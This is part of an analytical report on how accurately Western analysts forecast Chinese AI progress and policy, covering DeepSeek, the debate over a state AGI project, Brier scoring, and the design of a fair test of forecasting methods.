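In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which China is about even with it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the company's assumptions. For example, he doubts that China would use AI better than the United States if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. One reader objected that Ding barely considered the chance of very rapid progress in AI.

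| Forecast | Does it name a domestic pressure? | What happened | Would adding one have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After October 2022: Chinese AI would falter without the best chips | No | The best Chinese models were a few months behind by mid-2026, despite a shortage of computing power | No |
| About 2023: censorship would hold Chinese AI back | It cites party control, but none of the three pressures | The gap narrowed, and the CAC softened its 2023 rules | Slightly, since other agencies wanted growth |
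| Leahy, about 2023: no appreciable risk from outside the West | No | Chinese companies approached the frontier | No |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: key AGI breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months | No | Unresolved, since a successful theft could stay secret | No |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: six months behind in mid-2026 | No | Close, though estimates for public models were nearer two or three months | No |
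| Anthropic, May 2026: a large American lead or near-parity in 2028 | None that Ding mentions | Not yet due | Unknown |

The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, and other readers might fill it in differently. The comparison for *AI 2027* is also loose because Kokotajlo and colleagues measured the gap to the best American models, including unreleased ones that outsiders can't test.

### The DeepSeek surprise

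DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out the previous month. Only seven months before R1's release, Aschenbrenner had called Chinese models second-tier. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the American nor the Chinese government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations beforehand. If the Chinese government was surprised too, knowing more about its politics would not have helped a forecaster much.

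Technical knowledge would have been more useful. The World Economic Forum says DeepSeek's earlier V3 model beat leading models from Meta and Anthropic on common tests, partly because of two design choices. One was a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, and the other was multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory the model needs while it runs. V3 appeared in late 2024, so analysts had a few weeks' warning before R1. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before V3. An earlier forecast would have had to predict that some unknown Chinese laboratory would soon do something impressive.

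Three sources report that China has been catching up, but their estimates of how quickly vary widely. Graylin writes that the gap, once put at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three months by spring 2026. The German broadcaster DW says it fell from as much as five years to a few months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the difference in performance fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri's figures compare performance and the other two estimate time, so they cannot be combined into one trend.

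In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised the American technology industry again (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American technology may explain part of K3's success. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and others of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Chinese companies had also smuggled in restricted chips. Graylin, writing before K3, thinks critics exaggerate the role of copying. He argues that most laboratories distil each other's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

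Aschenbrenner's forecast was less accurate because it treated China as a unitary actor. He expected China to become a formidable competitor if the party "wakes up to AGI" and mobilises. Private companies closed most of the gap without that mobilisation. Graylin argues that Washington mistakes rival businesses for a state-directed monolith. Alibaba published its models to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to win over software developers.

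This competition, however, is between companies, not ministries or provinces. A forecaster could have considered all three domestic pressures and still missed it.

### What the government would do

This report has already discussed two of the policy forecasts, both by people who study Chinese institutions. Sheehan forecast a date for a draft AI law, and Sun and Zeng expected the CAC to revise its draft on generative AI.

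An early claim on LessWrong was that China lacked the resources to compete with America on AGI and had no interest in it. But in 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, had just recommended that the United States race to build it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made the most specific prediction. In their scenario, hawks in the party persuade China's leader in mid-2026 that he can no longer ignore AGI. He begins to nationalise AI research and orders companies to share what they know. Almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a group led by DeepCent, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

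In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that Beijing cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about racing to AGI. They thought Beijing's support for open-source models was unlikely to wane soon.

| Forecast | Does it name a domestic pressure? | What happened | Would adding one have helped? |
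|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong claim, before mid-2025: China has no interest in AGI | No | Several companies declared AGI their goal, and the 2026 five-year plan mentioned it | No |
| Sheehan, 2023: a draft AI law in late 2023 or 2024 | Yes, he described the agencies involved | No draft by November 2026 | He had already considered it |
| Sun and Zeng, 2023: the CAC would revise its draft | Yes, the influence of other agencies | Correct | They had already considered it |
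| Helberg, 2024: China is racing towards AGI | Not in the quoted claim | No visible state project on that scale | Perhaps, by making central control seem less likely |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: half of AI computing power pooled by mid-2026 | It mentions hawks in the party, but none of the three pressures | No sign of it | Somewhat |
| The Wire China, September 2025: support for open source would continue | No, it cites economic aims | Correct after a year, since the October 2026 draft export controls exempted open-source releases | It was already correct |

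The prediction that China would pool its computing power is the best candidate for an error that attention to domestic pressures would have reduced. Provinces had spent years building separate data centres, often with incompatible chips, and Beijing was still struggling to connect them. A forecaster who knew this would have doubted that half the country's AI computing power could serve one project by mid-2026. Companies also remained independent. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from its competitor Tencent, which would be unlikely during a nationalisation.

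But there is no evidence that Xi ordered a merger and that provinces or ministries blocked it. He may not have wanted one. In that case, Kokotajlo and colleagues misjudged the leadership's aims, and a forecaster could have avoided the error by reading Beijing's plans for AI adoption, without considering provincial rivalry. The main obstacle to using failed policy forecasts as evidence for domestic pressures is that a policy's absence doesn't show whether someone blocked it or the leadership never wanted it.

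*AI 2027* is also a scenario, and its authors describe much of it as guesswork. A scenario with many details will almost certainly get some wrong. If five independent details are each 70 per cent likely, the chance that all five come true is about 17 per cent. In the scenario, China steals an advanced American model in February 2027, so that detail cannot be checked yet.

### Does China have a state project to build AGI?

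American claims about a secret or centralised Chinese project are older than DeepSeek. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete with it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats the New Yorker's account, in which one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

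Helberg's claim had little support in his own commission's report. The journalist Garrison Lovely read the 793-page document and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending that America build it. But Reuters quoted Helberg, and Lovely expected far more people to read that story than the report.

Some researchers do think that Beijing is pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes AGI as a goal shared by China's national government and Chinese companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls it a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. Its examples include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Chasing artificial general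 intelligence* (2025), from the consultancy Sinolytics, dates explicit discussion of AGI in the Politburo to April 2023.

A government can take an interest in AGI without running a crash programme to build it. Lovely suggests a useful test for such a programme: whether the government has moved large amounts of computing power into projects it owns or has contracted. Transformer found no such concerted move in China by spring 2026. The state-backed institute in Beijing is weak evidence of a race as Americans understand it, because its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

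Official documents leave room for disagreement about whether China is racing to build AGI. The AI Plus plan of 2025 does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for it, though Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention in a consequential national policy document. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds more like a widely useful technology than a superweapon. Someone who relies on English summaries could therefore read the same sentence as evidence for or against a race.

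Chinese thinking may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article does not call for slowing down, and it may be the journal's own view. The post also says Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

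Aschenbrenner also thought that hopes for an international safety treaty were "fanciful", because both governments would be too afraid of falling behind. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". These are commitments to talk, which is much less than a treaty, so they do not refute him, but they suggest that the two governments can cooperate a little while competing.

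### When attention to domestic politics misled

People who argued in 2023 that censorship would hold Chinese AI back were paying attention to a real domestic pressure, the party's concern for stability. But the CAC softened its generative AI rules, and companies learned to build good models that avoid forbidden subjects. The American company Perplexity offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship. This suggests that companies could add political controls to a capable model without ruining it.

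Defenders of the argument on LessWrong say critics remember it as broader than it was, and that the prediction was only that a party obsessed with control would not be the first to build uncontrollable AGI. Nothing has refuted that, but the broader version, that control would keep Chinese models far behind, has clearly failed.

A related mistake was to infer what companies were doing from what the government wanted. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, in line with Beijing's priorities. That is a fair description of policy, but a 2026 article in The Wire China argues that some analysts took Beijing's focus on adoption to mean that Chinese laboratories weren't trying to build frontier models at all. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 then shocked them. These analysts understood the government's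 domestic aims reasonably well but went wrong because they treated companies and the state as a single actor.

Sheehan's forecast of an AI law was wrong for a different reason. He knew which agencies would have to agree, but the economic slump and the arrival of ChatGPT changed what the leadership wanted. A forecaster can know that ministries are rivals without knowing how strong the rivalry will be or whether something else will matter more.

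Forecasters can also use domestic politics to explain almost any result after the event, attributing a late rule to ministries' quarrels or an early one to their competing to please Xi. They can learn from the outcome only if they say in advance which effect they expect.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single yes-or-no question it is:

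Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Suppose two analysts in April 2023 had forecast whether the clause requiring chatbots to be "true and accurate" would survive in the final rules. The first took the CAC's draft as Beijing's settled view and gave the clause a 0.9 probability of surviving. The second expected other agencies to ask for changes and gave it 0.4. The clause did not survive, so the first analyst would have scored 0.81 and the second 0.16. If it had survived, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36.

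The second analyst did much better on this clause, but that may have been luck. If strict clauses like this survived 80 per cent of the time, the first analyst, always saying 0.9, would average 0.17 over many clauses, and the second, always saying 0.4, would average 0.32. The first would be the better forecaster but would still score worse on one clause in five. It would take about 30 unrelated clauses for the first analyst's average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. It would usually take many more if the two analysts' probabilities were closer together.

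Thirty clauses from one set of rules would not be enough either, because the leadership's turn towards growth in 2023 softened many clauses at once, making them closer to one case than to thirty. An analyst who always expected other agencies to soften the CAC's rules would have done well in 2023 and badly in 2021, when the algorithm rules became stricter.

None of the twelve forecasts in the tables gives a numerical probability, so we cannot use Brier scores to compare their accuracy. "No appreciable risk", for example, might mean a one or ten per cent chance.

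### Other reasons for error

Apart from bias, the most obvious reason Western forecasts might leave out domestic pressures is secrecy. Party leaders rarely publish their disagreements, and a company such as DeepSeek can make a breakthrough before the Chinese government notices. It may be sensible for an analyst to give little weight to a private dispute between ministries, because the evidence for it is weak.

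Language is another source of error. According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi*'s term for an "intelligence explosion" can also be read more loosely as a burst of intelligence. An analyst who sees only the first translation could easily exaggerate how far party thinking has moved. Much of the best evidence about Chinese AI is in ministry notices, court rulings and technical papers, and few people who write about the race can read them in Chinese. But reading Chinese would not have prevented every mistake. Sheehan had interviewed people involved in drafting the rules and still got the date for the AI law wrong.

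Analysts also repeat each other, and ten articles that rely on the same source are little better evidence than one. Many discussions of a Chinese race repeated a claim Helberg made in one interview, and the story that Lutnick's insult caused China's chip restrictions rested on one newspaper report.

The story of a race also helps the companies that tell it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Transformer lists many other examples:

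- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that strict rules on facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a proposed AI safety law would help China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for American AI policy, and invoked it in support of every one.
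- Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay came out. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Abiri argues that the story persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple message. A China that acts as one is a more useful rival for both purposes, because it is harder to demand an urgent response to a country whose ministries can't agree on an AI law.

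The claims could still be true. Aschenbrenner could profit from a race, but he was right that China would become a serious competitor. Many of these people probably believe what they say. Others benefit from the opposite view. Nvidia earns more if US officials think that selling chips to China is safe, and Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses there. Transformer itself discloses that its main funder also supported some of the organisations that shaped American policy on the race.

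Commercial interest explains some errors better than psychology does. The experiments on bias described earlier suggest honest mistakes, which analysts might correct once they learned more, but a company that benefits from a claim has less reason to correct it. Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim is the clearest example, if the official who called it a sales pitch was right. Commercial interest doesn't explain why Leahy and other AI safety advocates underestimated China, since they gained no contracts by doing so. They may have had a different motive, because it was easier to argue that America could slow down without falling behind if China was weak.

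### What would a fair test need?

No one appears to have tested whether considering domestic pressures improves forecasts of Chinese AI policy. The closest attempts are informal, and neither compares forecasters who considered these pressures with similar forecasters who did not. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects mostly bad predictions, so it cannot show how often people were right. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks only one man's forecasts against the evidence available in May 2026.

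A proper test would start with forecasting questions that have deadlines and clear answers. Will the State Council send an AI law to the legislature by 30 June 2027? Will the final export controls keep the exemption for open-source models? Will the NDRC sign the CAC's next set of AI rules? Someone other than the forecasters should choose the questions and include dull cases as well as famous ones. People who think the top leadership makes the decisions should help, so that the list does not favour disputes between ministries.

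The organisers would then randomly divide forecasters into three groups. One group would read a briefing on the three domestic pressures. Another would read an equally long and well-researched briefing on Xi's aims and recent instructions. A third would get only basic facts. Without the second group, the organisers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from learning about domestic pressures or simply from knowing more about China. Each group should include people who read Chinese, and everyone should give probabilities.

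The test would need dozens of largely unrelated questions and probably several years, because China issues only a few major AI rules a year. The organisers could get results sooner by adding questions about local subsidies, company penalties and technical standards. They could also use past cases if the forecasters didn't know the outcomes, though it would be hard to find specialists who didn't know how the 2023 rules turned out.

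Even then, the test would measure whether a briefing on domestic pressures helps people predict policy, not whether those pressures cause it. For example, censors might let online anger spread after Xi has already decided on a crackdown. An analyst who noticed the anger could then forecast the crackdown better, even though the anger didn't cause it.
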